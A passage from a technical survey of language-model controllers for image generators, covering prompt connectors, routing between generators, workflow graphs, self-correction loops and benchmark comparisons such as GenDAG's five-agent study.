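The controller can also send the generator some of its internal vectors (lists of numbers) instead of a written prompt. GILL (2023) trains a connector that converts a language model's output into the kind of vectors Stable Diffusion normally gets from its text encoder. MetaQueries (2025) adds trainable query vectors to the input of a frozen language model and trains a connector that passes the model's outputs for those queries to a diffusion model.

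Vectors can hold far more information than a short prompt. At 16 bits per number, 64 vectors of 2,048 numbers can hold about 2.1 million bits, compared with at most 1,661 for a 100-token prompt. But the language model computes the vectors from the conversation, so they cannot contain more about the user's request than the conversation does. If the user has typed one sentence, a written prompt can pass on all of it. Vectors have a clearer advantage when the conversation is long or includes pictures, because a written prompt would have to summarize that material.

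The generator also has to be able to use the vectors. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding* (2024) found that a diffusion model's pictures matched their prompts less closely when LLaMA3-8B was used directly as the encoder than when the smaller T5-XL was, even though LLaMA3-8B is better at language understanding. One reason is that a language model is trained to predict the next token, so its vectors don't necessarily summarize the prompt well. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a frozen language model as its encoder, but its denoising network was trained to use that model's output.

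Lian and colleagues compared GILL with Visual ChatGPT, which sends Stable Diffusion a written prompt. In their examples, both failed on three of the four kinds of prompt that layouts could handle. Lian and colleagues attribute the failures to the text embedding that both systems use to pass information to Stable Diffusion, because it represents positions poorly. Replacing the written prompt, as GILL does, therefore did not remove the bottleneck. The comparison is small and uses an old generator, but newer hybrid designs have not solved the problem either. BLIP3-o NEXT, which combines an autoregressive model with diffusion, had the highest overall score in Elfatairy and colleagues' test, yet its accuracy fell from 67.2% with one requirement to 48.7% with one prohibition.

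Prompts written in words are much easier to reuse. Claude can send the same prompt to FLUX.1 Krea and Qwen-Image, or to a generator released next month, while a learned connection works only with the models it was trained for. People can also read and edit a prompt. If the scarf ends up on the cat, the user can check whether the prompt described the otter wearing it, which they couldn't do with a list of vectors.

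## How the controller chooses models and corrects their images

The same prompt can go to any generator, so a controller can also choose which one to use, which researchers call routing. HuggingGPT chose models by their descriptions and download counts, which are poor evidence of whether a generator can draw exactly five hamburgers.

### Routing from test results

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OctoT2I*, present a router that tests each generator before relying on it. For a prompt p, the ideal choice is the cheapest generator that makes a good enough picture:

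t*(p) = the generator t with the lowest cost c(t) for which q(t(p), p) ≥ θ.

Here q is a score for how well the picture matches the prompt, and θ is the lowest acceptable score, normally 0.8. The router has to estimate q before the picture is made, so it uses scores from practice prompts. These prompts cover seven kinds of requirement, such as colour, position and counting, with 10 prompts for each combination of them. The generator makes five pictures for each prompt, and a judge model scores them.

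Seven kinds of requirement can be combined in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 ways, so testing every combination at ten prompts each would take 1,270 prompts per generator. To save time, the router tests a combination only if the generator has passed every simpler combination within it. For example, if a generator fails at counting apples, the router does not test it on counting red apples. This rule reduced the average to 370 prompts per generator without changing the final score.

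The router turns the results into a written profile of each generator, and a small language model uses the profiles to choose a generator. The router sends "a photo of a snowboard" to SD-Turbo, which is very fast, and a request for five hamburgers to Flow-GRPO, the strongest of the five generators. If the picture scores below θ, the router can try again, for up to four rounds in total. It then returns the best picture.

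On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, OctoT2I scored 0.96 using measured profiles of the generators, while Flow-GRPO alone scored 0.93. OctoT2I's score fell to 0.93 with profiles written by experts, and to 0.85 when it relied on GPT-5's prior knowledge of the generators. The gain over Flow-GRPO therefore depended on the measured profiles, although the option of several attempts may also account for some of it.

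The average time per picture fell by about 47%, from 19.07 to 10.02 seconds. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a 90.3% speedup.

Extra attempts don't make up for choosing generators poorly. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, OctoT2I scored 0.66 with its usual router but only 0.54 when it picked generators at random, which is lower than the 0.63 that Flow-GRPO scored alone.

A system with a router can also score lower than its strongest generator does alone. Adding FLUX.1-dev and GPT-Image-1 to OctoT2I took only 130 more test prompts and raised its score on WISE, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, from 0.54 to 0.71. But *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 0.80 for GPT-Image-1 alone. The two tests may differ, but a router that accepts the cheapest passable picture will sometimes miss a better one.

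The possible gain in quality from routing is often small because generators tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose the best generator succeeds on 90 of 100 prompts and a cheaper one succeeds on 70, including 66 of those 90. A perfect router would succeed on only four more prompts than the best generator alone, and a router that makes mistakes loses a prompt whenever it sends the cheaper generator one that only the best generator can handle.

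In *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation* (2026), a quality-first router barely outperformed the best single generator, ERNIE, and cost more. A version that also factored in cost matched ERNIE's score at 21.3% lower cost, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small loss in quality.

### Routing between whole procedures

The best procedure also varies from prompt to prompt. A prompt for a snowboard needs one call to a generator, while a prompt for a new mascot may need a web search first. *GenRouter* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a router that chooses both a generator and one of nine procedures. The simplest procedure sends the prompt to the generator unchanged, and the most elaborate can search the web, sketch with code, inspect the image and retry.

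A small language model first rates the request from 0 to 5 on seven needs, such as outside facts and exact layout. The most elaborate procedure is available only if at least two needs score 3 or more. From past runs on similar prompts, the router then estimates each option's quality S, cost C and delay L. It drops any option that another one matches or beats on all three, and picks the highest value of

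U = S − λ₁C − λ₂L,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much quality the router will give up to save money and time.

Chen and colleagues compared several policies on 500 prompts from nine benchmarks:

| Policy | Score | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 62.51 | $0 | 0 hours |
| Most elaborate procedure every time | 73.53 | $6.27 | 8.78 hours |
| GenRouter | 73.52 | $1.37 | 1.76 hours |
| Router assembles its own procedure from separate steps | 65.00 | $2.03 | 2.91 hours |

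GenRouter matched the most elaborate procedure for 22% of the cost. The router did worse when given more freedom, because it called tools redundantly and ran unstable procedures. On five other sets of prompts, GenRouter cost an average of $2.97 per set, compared with $59.70 for GEMS, which puts every prompt through the same loop.

These figures leave out the cost and running time of the image generator. If a generator is expensive, a procedure that redraws a picture several times is much worse value than it appears in the table. GenRouter also learned from scores that each benchmark's own scorer gave to sample prompts, and most users have no such scorer.

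GenRouter scored slightly lower when it could choose between two generators than when it used only the better one. It averaged 71.3 with Qwen-Image alone, 68.1 with Z-Image alone, and 70.2 with both. The counted costs were almost the same, so using Qwen-Image every time would have been better.

### Building a workflow as a graph

Some controllers build their own procedures with more guidance. ComfyUI is a program in which users assemble image workflows as graphs. Each node performs one operation, and the connections carry its result to the next node. The simplest workflow is a chain:

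```
load generator → encode prompt → denoise → decode → save picture
```

*COMFYCLAW* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model 17 tools for editing such graphs. The model can add or connect nodes, change settings, apply different prompts to different regions, or repaint part of a picture. The software checks the connections before it runs the workflow. A judge model then scores and criticizes the picture, and the controller uses the criticism to change the graph.

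One prompt was for four purple lions, and the first picture scored 0.33 out of 1. The controller added two LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that adjust a generator, and a node that gave the lions and the background separate prompts. The final picture had four purple lions and scored 0.91. The node ties the word "purple" to one part of the picture, which repeating the word in a rewritten prompt cannot do.

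Li and colleagues logged 35,612 changes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made to workflows. Only 39.3% altered the wording of a prompt. Another 35.8% altered numerical settings, such as how strongly the picture should follow the prompt, and 11.4% involved regions of the picture.

ComfyClaw also turns its successes and failures into skills, which are written instructions for later requests. It keeps a new skill if the average score on three fresh prompts does not fall. Three prompts are a weak test, since a useless skill could easily pass by chance. ComfyClaw and OctoT2I are among the few systems that use experience with one request to change how they handle later ones, so Huang and colleagues place both at the highest of their levels of control.

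With Claude as the controller and Z-Image-Turbo as the generator, ComfyClaw averaged 77.78 on four sets of prompts, compared with 67.94 when Claude built a workflow once without feedback. This comparison does not show the gain over the generator alone. Across all the controllers and generators, the full system scored about 10 points higher than the single-pass version, and about four of those points came from the new skills. Two human annotators who did not know which system had made each picture also preferred ComfyClaw's.

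More control helps only if the controller is capable. With LongCat-Image as the generator in both cases, the single-pass version averaged 67.08 when Claude was the controller and 39.07 when the small model Gemma-4-E4B was.

### Inspecting and repairing a picture

Most of ComfyClaw's gain over a single pass came from its closed loop, which has six steps in its usual form:

1. The controller turns the request into yes-or-no questions.
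2. The generator makes a picture.
3. A judge model, often the controller itself, answers the questions from the picture.
4. The controller looks for the cause of each failure.
5. It rewrites the prompt, edits part of the picture or starts again.
6. The loop stops when every answer is yes or the budget runs out.

*Self-correcting LLM-controlled Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an early correction method that used boxes, like the layouts of Lian and colleagues. One language model listed the objects in the request, and another proposed changes to their boxes. GPT-4 proposed more accurate changes when it wrote out its reasoning first. Boxes are good for correcting an object's position, but they cannot record details such as whether a panda looks sleepy.

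The request for a cat and an otter shows what a current controller needs at each step. Suppose the user wants the otter to wear the scarf, but the controller sends the generator the user's ambiguous wording. The answers might be:

| Question | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a gray cat? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have tabby stripes? | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Is it hugging an otter? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
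| Is there an orange scarf? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the otter wearing the scarf? | **No** | Yes | Yes |

In picture 1, the cat is wearing the scarf. To find out why, the controller needs the picture, the user's request and the prompt it sent. The prompt did not specify who was wearing the scarf, so the controller adds "The otter is wearing an orange scarf" and has the generator draw a new picture.

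Picture 2 has the scarf in the right place, but the cat has lost its stripes. The controller will detect this only if it asks all five questions again, instead of just the one that failed. The prompt already mentions a tabby, so the error probably came from the generator. So the controller has an image editor change only the cat's fur, an edit that requires the cat's position in the picture. It then checks everything in picture 3, including the scarf.

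Pictures 1 and 2 both pass four of the five questions, so the number of passes cannot show which is better. ComfyClaw adds a quality score s from 0 to 10 and calculates

r = 0.6 × (share of questions passed) + 0.4 × s/10.

If s is 7 for picture 1 and 8 for picture 2, their totals are 0.76 and 0.80. With only these totals, the controller could choose which picture to keep but not identify what to repair.

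### Training a controller to correct itself

*GenAgent* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary language model may be bad at controlling an image generator. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts pictures. The model's tool calls failed 13.36% of the time, and inspecting the pictures improved its results by only 0.36%.

GenAgent trains this model to run the whole loop. From the request q, the model writes its reasoning T₁ and a prompt P₁, and the generator returns a picture I₁. The model then writes a judgment J₁ and either stops or continues with new reasoning and a new prompt. After two rounds, the full record is

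q, T₁, P₁, I₁, J₁, T₂, P₂, I₂, J₂.

The model first learned from 32,000 examples that larger models had written. The examples came from prompts on which the generator FLUX.1-dev had failed three times in a row, so there was usually something to correct. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each request, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An attempt earned 0.7 if the final picture met every condition, and up to 0.3 more if each picture improved on the one before.

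On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.325 with the original prompts, 0.482 when the trained model rewrote each prompt once, and 0.561 with up to two rounds. Two-thirds of the gain came from rewriting the prompt before the controller had seen any image. On WISE, rewriting raised the score from 0.55 to 0.67, and inspecting the images raised it only to 0.69.

The training also carried over to Qwen-Image, a generator the model had not used before. GenAgent raised Qwen-Image's GenEval++ score from 0.668 to 0.725.

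### Remembering what failed

GEMS uses a larger general model, Kimi K2.5, and focuses on what the controller remembers between rounds. It makes up to five pictures and keeps every prompt, picture and set of answers, with a short summary of what the controller learned. He and colleagues tested different versions with Z-Image-Turbo on GenEval 2, a benchmark of complex prompts:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
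| Generator alone | 31.0 |
| Basic loop | 52.4 |
| Loop that remembers prompts and answers | 55.8 |
| Pictures also remembered | 58.9 |
| Full reasoning also remembered | 59.2 |
| Short summaries instead of full reasoning | 61.4 |
| Written skills added | 63.5 |

Keeping the earlier pictures helped, but keeping the controller's full reasoning added almost nothing. The summaries worked better, perhaps because they left out repetition. Memory and skills improved the system and reduced the average number of pictures from 3.26 to 2.80.

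*SCOPE* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) organizes the record by requirement. It lists the objects in the request, the conditions they must meet and any facts still unknown. After each picture, a judge marks every object and condition as passed, failed or uncertain.

The controller chooses its next step based on the cause of the failure. If it lacks information about a mascot's appearance, it searches for a picture of the mascot. If the prompt left out a requirement, it rewrites the prompt. It edits the picture if the fault is in one area, and redraws it if the faults are widespread. This makes the controller less likely to reword a clear prompt when the generator made the mistake.

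### How repairs go wrong

A controller that misreads a picture may repair something that was already right. Requests in Gen-Arena, Ren and colleagues' benchmark, average 15 objects and conditions. If the judge is right about each one 98% of the time, independently, a perfect picture would pass every check with a probability of 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, so the loop would try to repair about a quarter of perfect pictures. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the opposite one, that the judge passes a picture with a real fault. In ComfyClaw, one model is both controller and judge, so no other model checks its judgments.

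Repairs can also damage parts of an image that were already correct. He et al. tested several systems on prompts that required long Chinese text in the picture. Z-Image-Turbo scored 0.932 alone, 0.807 with Maestro's loop, and 0.760 with another loop, CRAFT. Maestro checks new prompts against the user's intent, but this did not prevent the drop in score.

Prompt rewriting probably caused the drop, since rewriting without any loop reduced the score to 0.495. The extra attempts did not cause it, because choosing among five pictures without changing the prompt scored 0.937. GEMS, which has a special skill for text, scored 0.940. On English text, CRAFT raised the score from 0.912 to 0.951, but Maestro's loop lowered it to 0.877 and rewriting alone lowered it to 0.571.

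GenAgent may have a similar problem with generators that are already good. It raised Qwen-Image's overall score on GenEval++, but the score for colours fell from 0.875 to 0.775. Judging by the scores, there were probably only 40 colour prompts, so the drop is four pictures and could be chance.

Another possible cause of damage is that ComfyClaw's instructions tell the controller to list "text" among the things to avoid in every picture, which could interfere with a request for a shop sign.

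Keeping the best picture so far limits the harm from a bad correction. When ComfyClaw was asked for a clock to the left of three glass pigs, the pigs disappeared in one attempt and the clock in another, but it eventually reached a score of 0.96. ComfyClaw returns its best picture, so it would have returned an earlier one if the last attempt had been bad. GenAgent always returns the last picture, even if an earlier one was better.

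Repeated edits can also alter fine detail outside the edited area, because many editors compress the whole picture and then reconstruct it. After several edits, a face that nobody asked to change may look slightly different. The controller can reduce this drift by returning to an earlier picture and combining the remaining corrections in one edit, or by copying the areas that should not change from an earlier picture into the new one.

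Stopping at the right time is difficult too. A loop stops too early if the judge misses a fault or the passing score is too low. OctoT2I's results improved as Jiang and colleagues raised the passing score, θ, but most of the improvement came by 0.8, and higher values mainly added time. GenAgent's third round helped less than its second, partly because the generator had some limits that no prompt could overcome.

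Ambiguous requests can keep a loop running unnecessarily. Jiang and colleagues found that GenAgent sometimes switched between valid interpretations. In the cat and otter example, it might move the scarf back and forth between the animals. Choosing an interpretation before generating the first image, or asking the user, would prevent this.

### Repair or another draw?

Each round of a loop also gives the generator another chance to succeed by luck. If a single picture succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent pictures succeeds with probability

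1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Ren and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. On Gen-Arena, a picture succeeds only if every object and condition is right. All the systems below used Nano Banana Pro:

| Method | Requests satisfied |
|---|---|
| One picture from the original prompt | 21% |
| Best of three pictures from the original prompt | 40% |
| Three rounds of general criticism and rewriting | 39% |
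| SCOPE without repair | 42% |
| Full SCOPE, up to three attempts | 60% |

If p were 0.21 for every request, at least one of three pictures would succeed about 51% of the time. The actual figure was 40%, because some requests are much harder than others and fail repeatedly. Two extra draws still nearly doubled the success rate without any repair, and general criticism did no better.

The comparison favours the extra draws in one respect, because the benchmark's official judge picked the best of the three images. An ordinary user would not have this judge and might pick a worse one. SCOPE still satisfied 20 percentage points more of the requests, so extra draws alone cannot explain its success. Repair does not account for the whole gain either, because SCOPE also looked up missing facts.

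The version without repair is a closer comparison because it kept the search and reasoning. Adding repair gained another 18 percentage points. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains of the version without repair to the initial picture, so it may have made only one picture per request. If so, some of the 18 points could have come from generating extra pictures.

GEMS reports similar results. On GenEval 2, choosing the best of five pictures raised Z-Image-Turbo's score from 31.0 to 43.5, while the basic loop raised it to 52.4. Extra draws alone therefore achieved more than half of the loop's gain, as He and colleagues partly acknowledge. But the loop reached its higher score with only about three pictures on average.

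The pictures in GEMS also improved on average over successive rounds, with the share of requirements they met rising from 62.2% to 71.4%. Drawing repeatedly from an unchanged prompt can improve the best picture but should leave the average about the same, so this rise is evidence that the controller was correcting its prompts. Without memory and skills, the average fluctuated from round to round on a benchmark of spatial prompts.

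## What orchestration adds when the generator stays the same

The tests of search, routing and repair described so far used different generators, controllers and judges, so their gains are hard to compare. *GenDAG*, a November 2026 paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, compares five agents under the same conditions: its own, GEMS, SCOPE, Mind-Brush and GenRouter. All five use the open generator Qwen-Image-2.1 with frozen weights and the language model MiMo-V2.6-Flash as controller. Any improvement over the generator alone must therefore come from the rest of the pipeline.

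### A plan for the missing snowman

One test request is for a scene on a lawn before something melted. It describes what was left afterward, including three stones in a puddle and a scarf on a fence post, but never mentions a snowman. Used on its own, Qwen-Image-2.1 drew the melted scene. GPT-Image-2 drew a snowman, but it added a fourth stone and left a second scarf on the fence.

GEMS, which checks its pictures and retries, also drew a snowman and a second scarf. Its controller had written the prompt and the checking questions separately. One question was whether a red scarf was draped over the post, so the faulty picture passed.

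GenDAG's controller first works out what the earlier scene looked like, then uses that scene for both the prompt and the final checks. It builds a plan for each request from twelve operations:

| Purpose | Operations |
|---|---|
| Interpret the request | `Analyze` finds what to look up or work out; `Decompose` lists requirements that can be checked |
| Find information | `SearchText`, `SearchImage`, and `SkillQuery`, which loads written advice on prompting |
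| Prepare the generator's input | `Reason`, `Rewrite`, `SelectStyle`, and `CodeExec`, which draws a layout with code |
| Make the picture | `Generate`, `Edit`, and `RefineLoop`, which generates, checks and revises the prompt up to twice |

For the snowman, the plan is roughly:

```
request ─┬→ Analyze → SearchText → Reason → Rewrite ─┐
         └→ Decompose ───────────────────────────────┴→ RefineLoop → picture
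```

This is a dependency graph like HuggingGPT's, but every result also has a type. `Reason` produces facts, `Rewrite` produces a prompt and `Decompose` produces a checklist. Without types, a controller could pass the checklist to the generator as a prompt, and the generator might draw the checklist's questions in the picture.

Ordinary software runs 17 checks on the plan before any operation starts. It rejects plans with loops, missing inputs, mismatched types or more than 15 operations, and reports to the controller what needs fixing. These checks probably contribute little to the scores, because only 48 of 5,320 first plans were invalid. The controller repaired 46 of those 48 at the first attempt when it received a specific error message, and 41 when it received only a notice that the plan had failed. The checks cannot detect when a well-formed plan is based on a wrong fact.

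After the plan has run, the controller uses yes-or-no questions to check the picture. The questions cover the facts it inferred as well as the user's words, so they can catch the extra scarf. If any answer is no, the controller revises the prompt and generates again, up to three times. GenDAG returns the picture with the most yes answers.

### What the five benchmarks test

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts that don't name what the picture should show. For example, "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" requires a violin. The prompts cover culture, time and space, and natural science. The original score gives 70% of the weight to showing the right thing, 20% to realism and 10% to beauty. GenDAG uses a later, verified version in which each picture either passes or fails.

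GenEval 2 tests composition: whether a picture has the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. It replaces GenEval, whose automatic scorer has become unreliable for modern pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's scorer had failed and judged 190 of them correct. GenEval 2 scores each prompt by the geometric mean of its judge's answers, so one clear failure lowers the score sharply. If the judge gives four requirements a 95% probability of being met and the fifth 5%, the ordinary average is 77% but the geometric mean is 53%.

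T2I-CoReBench, from *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), covers four kinds of composition and eight kinds of reasoning. It has 1,080 long prompts and about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. The snowman request is an example of reconstructive reasoning, in which the generator must infer an earlier scene from clues.

The last two benchmarks depend more on outside knowledge. AgentGen-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, often requires legible text as well. In their own tests, leading open generators scored only 21 to 28 out of 100 on such requests. Mind-Bench, which He and colleagues released with Mind-Brush, has 350 text requests about puzzles and recent or obscure subjects, and 150 more that include a picture.

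### Scores with the same open generator

The table gives scores out of 100. "Official enhancement" is the prompt rewriter supplied for Qwen-Image-2.1, without search or checking. The Mind-Bench column covers only the text requests, because GEMS and GenRouter did not accept pictures in this test.

| Method | WISE | GenEval 2 | T2I-CoReBench | AgentGen-Bench | Mind-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
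| Qwen-Image-2.1 alone | 45.90 | 15.00 | 64.13 | 33.07 | 8.57 |
| Official enhancement | 71.30 | 55.19 | 73.40 | 59.28 | 28.29 |
| GEMS | 83.60 | 77.09 | 87.06 | 56.60 | 37.14 |
| Mind-Brush | 84.40 | 50.86 | 82.86 | 44.38 | 50.86 |
| GenRouter | 83.30 | 67.79 | 80.16 | 44.32 | 46.57 |
| SCOPE | 85.90 | 69.19 | 85.45 | 57.61 | 63.43 |
| GenDAG | 88.70 | 79.53 | 89.32 | 57.67 | 52.00 |
| GPT-Image-2 alone | 82.60 | 81.04 | 84.13 | 73.52 | 59.71 |
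| GPT-Image-2 with GenDAG | 89.30 | 84.12 | 91.60 | 68.75 | 60.00 |

GenDAG nearly doubled Qwen-Image-2.1's score on WISE and raised it more than fivefold on GenEval 2. But prompt rewriting alone achieved 59% of GenDAG's gain on WISE, 62% on GenEval 2 and 37% on T2I-CoReBench. On AgentGen-Bench, prompt rewriting did slightly better than GenDAG.

The score of 15.00 on GenEval 2 also makes the gain look larger than it would with most generators. Qwen-Image-2512, an older model, scored 35.06 alone and 75.41 with GenDAG. Qwen-Image-2.1 seems to need expanded prompts, so its score with the official prompt enhancement is a more realistic baseline. Over that baseline, GenDAG added 17.40 points on WISE, 24.34 on GenEval 2 and 15.92 on T2I-CoReBench.

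The largest gains came on prompts that require the generator to infer the subject. GenDAG raised the average score on T2I-CoReBench from 87.03 to 93.52 for composition prompts and from 52.69 to 87.23 for reasoning prompts. On reconstructive reasoning, Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 18.02 alone, 37.10 with the official enhancement and 79.39 with GenDAG. GPT-Image-2 alone scored 55.05.

The other agents' weak results mostly match the operations they lack. Mind-Brush never inspects its pictures, and it did worse than the official enhancement on GenEval 2. GEMS cannot search the web, and it scored lowest of the five agents on Mind-Bench. GenDAG can do both, but SCOPE still beat it by more than 11 points on Mind-Bench, so having more operations is not always enough.

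The comparison has two weaknesses. GenDAG's developers adapted the rival agents themselves, and the searches used stored results from earlier runs on the same benchmarks instead of the live web, where useful pages may be harder to find.

### Smaller gains with GPT-Image-2

GenDAG improved scores much less when it controlled GPT-Image-2, by 6.70 points on WISE, 3.07 on GenEval 2, 7.47 on T2I-CoReBench and 3.60 on Mind-Bench overall. It gained only 0.29 points on Mind-Bench's text requests, so nearly all of the Mind-Bench improvement came from requests that included a picture.

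These averages include some losses. On WISE, GenDAG passed 115 requests that GPT-Image-2 had failed on its own, but the net gain was only 67, so GenDAG must have failed 48 that GPT-Image-2 had passed on its own. Chance could explain some of the changes in both directions, but a user who always sends requests through the agent will sometimes get a worse picture.

On AgentGen-Bench, GenDAG lowered GPT-Image-2's score by 4.78 points. If OpenAI's service already searches the web, as Wang and colleagues suspect, GenDAG's searches may have added little. Rewriting may also have harmed the text in the pictures, as it did when Z-Image-Turbo rendered long Chinese passages.

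Orchestration can still help a strong generator a lot when the task depends on facts the generator does not have. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WeAgent-MMGenEdit*, tested GPT-Image-2 on 150 requests for new pictures and 150 for edits. The requests involve facts such as the latest rankings or the real appearance of a particular product, and 94% need at least five retrieval steps. The controllers could search for text and images, inspect the results, and use code to lay out the facts and pictures.

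| Controller and method | New pictures | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.79 | 48.99 |
| Kimi K2.6, rewriting only | 51.28 | 50.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 with tools | 65.73 | 65.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 with tools | 74.06 | 73.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with tools | 51.86 | 45.80 |

Rewriting the prompt achieved little here because Kimi K2.6 could not add facts it had not learned. Giving the same model tools raised the score by about another 15 points. With the same tools, Qwen3-VL, a much smaller model, produced worse edits than GPT-Image-2 did directly from the user's request.

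### The cost of a better picture

GenDAG called its language model about 54 times, used 340,000 tokens (including cached input) and made 3.2 pictures for each successful WISE request. For T2I-CoReBench, it needed about 69 calls, 380,000 tokens and 4.9 pictures. That much computation is hard to justify for a gain of 16 or 17 points over the official enhancement, unless the user would otherwise spend a long time correcting the picture by hand.

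Much of this work does not require planning everything in advance. The researchers also tested a ReAct agent that had the same models, operations and final checks but worked step by step, as AutoGPT does.

| | WISE: GenDAG | WISE: ReAct | T2I-CoReBench: GenDAG | T2I-CoReBench: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.70 | 88.30 | 89.32 | 89.62 |
| Language-model calls | 53.94 | 61.13 | 68.60 | 79.69 |
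| Tokens | 340,000 | 564,000 | 380,000 | 704,000 |
| Pictures made or edited | 3.23 | 2.96 | 4.85 | 4.52 |

A complete plan saved 40–46% of the tokens, but the two agents' pictures were practically equal in quality. The improvement over Qwen-Image-2.1 alone must therefore come mainly from operations both agents share, such as reasoning, search and checking.

GenDAG's plans vary with the task. Of its plans for WISE, 81.50% included a text search and 2.80% included `RefineLoop`, compared with 9.25% and 74.13% for GenEval 2. This helps GenDAG avoid unnecessary searches, such as looking up facts for a prompt that asks for five red apples, although the ReAct agent also made few of these.

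### Could the generator already make these pictures?

GenDAG leaves Qwen-Image-2.1's weights unchanged, but it can use reference images, edits and layouts drawn with code, which might let it make pictures that no prompt could produce. If the generator could already have made all of these pictures given the right prompt, then GenDAG narrowed the steerability gap without enlarging the producible set.

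When a picture fails the final checks, GenDAG generates the next one without reference images. One of these later pictures replaced the original in 67.05% of runs. In those runs, the returned picture apparently came from a written prompt alone, so anyone who had typed that prompt with the same seed and settings should have got nearly the same picture.

Retrieved images cannot explain much of the gain on the three main benchmarks either. GenDAG searched for images in 9% of its WISE plans, fewer than 1% of its T2I-CoReBench plans and none of its GenEval 2 plans. It searched in 52% of its plans for Mind-Bench's text requests. The generator may well have been unable to make some of the resulting pictures from text alone, particularly if they showed a person or product missing from its training data.

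The GenDAG paper does not report how often the system used code or edits, but its GenEval 2 plans averaged only 4.04 operations. A plan with `RefineLoop` normally also needs `Decompose` and `Rewrite`, and `Analyze` makes four, which leaves little room for other operations. The WeAgent-MMGenEdit tests give a rough idea of how much code layouts can add. With Qwen3-VL and GPT-Image-2, the layouts raised the score by 2.83 points for new pictures and 2.50 for edits. A better controller might use them more effectively, but these gains are small compared with GenDAG's.

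Extra samples raise a different problem, because GenDAG may have succeeded partly by drawing several pictures and keeping the best. Qwen-Image-2.1 alone passed 45.9% of the WISE requests. If every request had that same chance on each draw, at least one of three pictures would pass

1 − (1 − 0.459)³ ≈ 84%

of the time, which is close to GenDAG's 88.7%. The researchers did not test the best of several pictures from the original prompt, so their results cannot exclude this explanation.

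That estimate is too high, because a generator that does not infer the snowman will probably draw a puddle every time. Two other systems provide better evidence, because their developers measured the gain before the controller inspected or repaired any picture.

*RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added the parts of its agent one at a time. The controller clarifies the request, lists what it needs to know, searches and reasons, then checks and corrects the picture. Like GenDAG, RS-Gen comes from Xiaomi, so the two are not fully independent, but RS-Gen uses a different generator and controller. *Qwen-Image-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to control Qwen-Image-2.0 and switched off the feedback loop for some tests. Besides WISE and Mind-Bench, the two teams used RISEBench, which tests edits that require reasoning, and IA-Bench, which tests planning, reasoning, search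 and memory.

| System and benchmark | Generator or editor alone | Agent without feedback | Agent with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Gen, WISE | 51.0 | 79.4 | 82.3 |
| RS-Gen, RISEBench | 19.4 | 35.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-Image-Agent, WISE | 79.5 | 90.2 | – |
| Qwen-Image-Agent, Mind-Bench | 23 | 42 | – |
| Qwen-Image-Agent, IA-Bench | 17.4 | 42.1 | 45.4 |

Where results with and without feedback are both available, the agents achieved 80–91% of their gain without feedback. Extra samples therefore cannot be the main reason agents do well on requests with missing knowledge. In RS-Gen, the search and reasoning step added 20.9 points on WISE, compared with 7.5 for the two steps before it.

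GenEval 2 is different because its prompts already state what the picture should contain. GenDAG's plans for it rely heavily on checking and redrawing. Extra draws alone achieved more than half of the basic GEMS loop's gain on this benchmark, so they could also explain much of the 24-point difference between GenDAG and the official enhancement.

RS-Gen's results with other generators also suggest that a generator with a low WISE score can still draw well. Alone, Z-Image scored 43.9 and Qwen-Image scored 51.0. With RS-Gen, Z-Image scored 84.4 and Qwen-Image scored 82.3. Z-Image was apparently worse at inferring what an indirect prompt meant, but no worse at drawing the answer once the controller had supplied it. However, some of the gain may have come from reference images, which RS-Gen's search step can provide.

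### When a better prompt is not enough

The generator still limits what the agent can achieve. On AgentGen-Bench, every method that used Qwen-Image-2.1 scored at least 14 points below GPT-Image-2 alone. The *GenDAG* paper attributes this gap to the open generator's difficulty with text-heavy pictures. The controller can find the correct wording for a poster and put it in the prompt, but it relies on the generator to draw the letters correctly.

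In Qwen-Image-Agent, Zhang and colleagues replaced one model at a time. The full system scored 45.4 on IA-Bench. It scored 28.3 with the older Qwen-Image as the generator and 27.8 with weaker Qwen models as the controller. The two losses were almost equal, but they affected different tasks. With the older generator, the system did worst on planning tasks, such as arranging a given number of objects, where its pass rate fell from 45.3% to 19.3%. Its pass rate on reasoning tasks was much higher, at 30.7%. With the weaker controller, the system kept nearly all of its reasoning score but lost more than half of its pass rate on search tasks.

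Giving the generator more information can also worsen its results. Zhang and colleagues found that editing models are less reliable with several reference images than with one, and that irrelevant images distort the result. GenSearcher, an agent that searches for images too readily, scored 17.3 on IA-Bench, no better than Qwen-Image-2.0 alone. In long conversations, the accumulated images sometimes exceeded the input limits of Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro, and generation failed. Qwen-Image-Agent avoids this by passing on only the images relevant to the current request.

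Training the generator is the most direct way to test whether it was limiting the results. WeAgent-MMGenEdit (Zhang et al.) first trained a controller and connected it to the standard Qwen-Image models. The score rose from 21.25 to 33.54 for new pictures and from 24.74 to 38.50 for edits. It then kept the controller fixed and trained Qwen's image editor on the kinds of prompts and reference images that such controllers send, which raised the scores to 47.39 for new pictures and 49.98 for edits.

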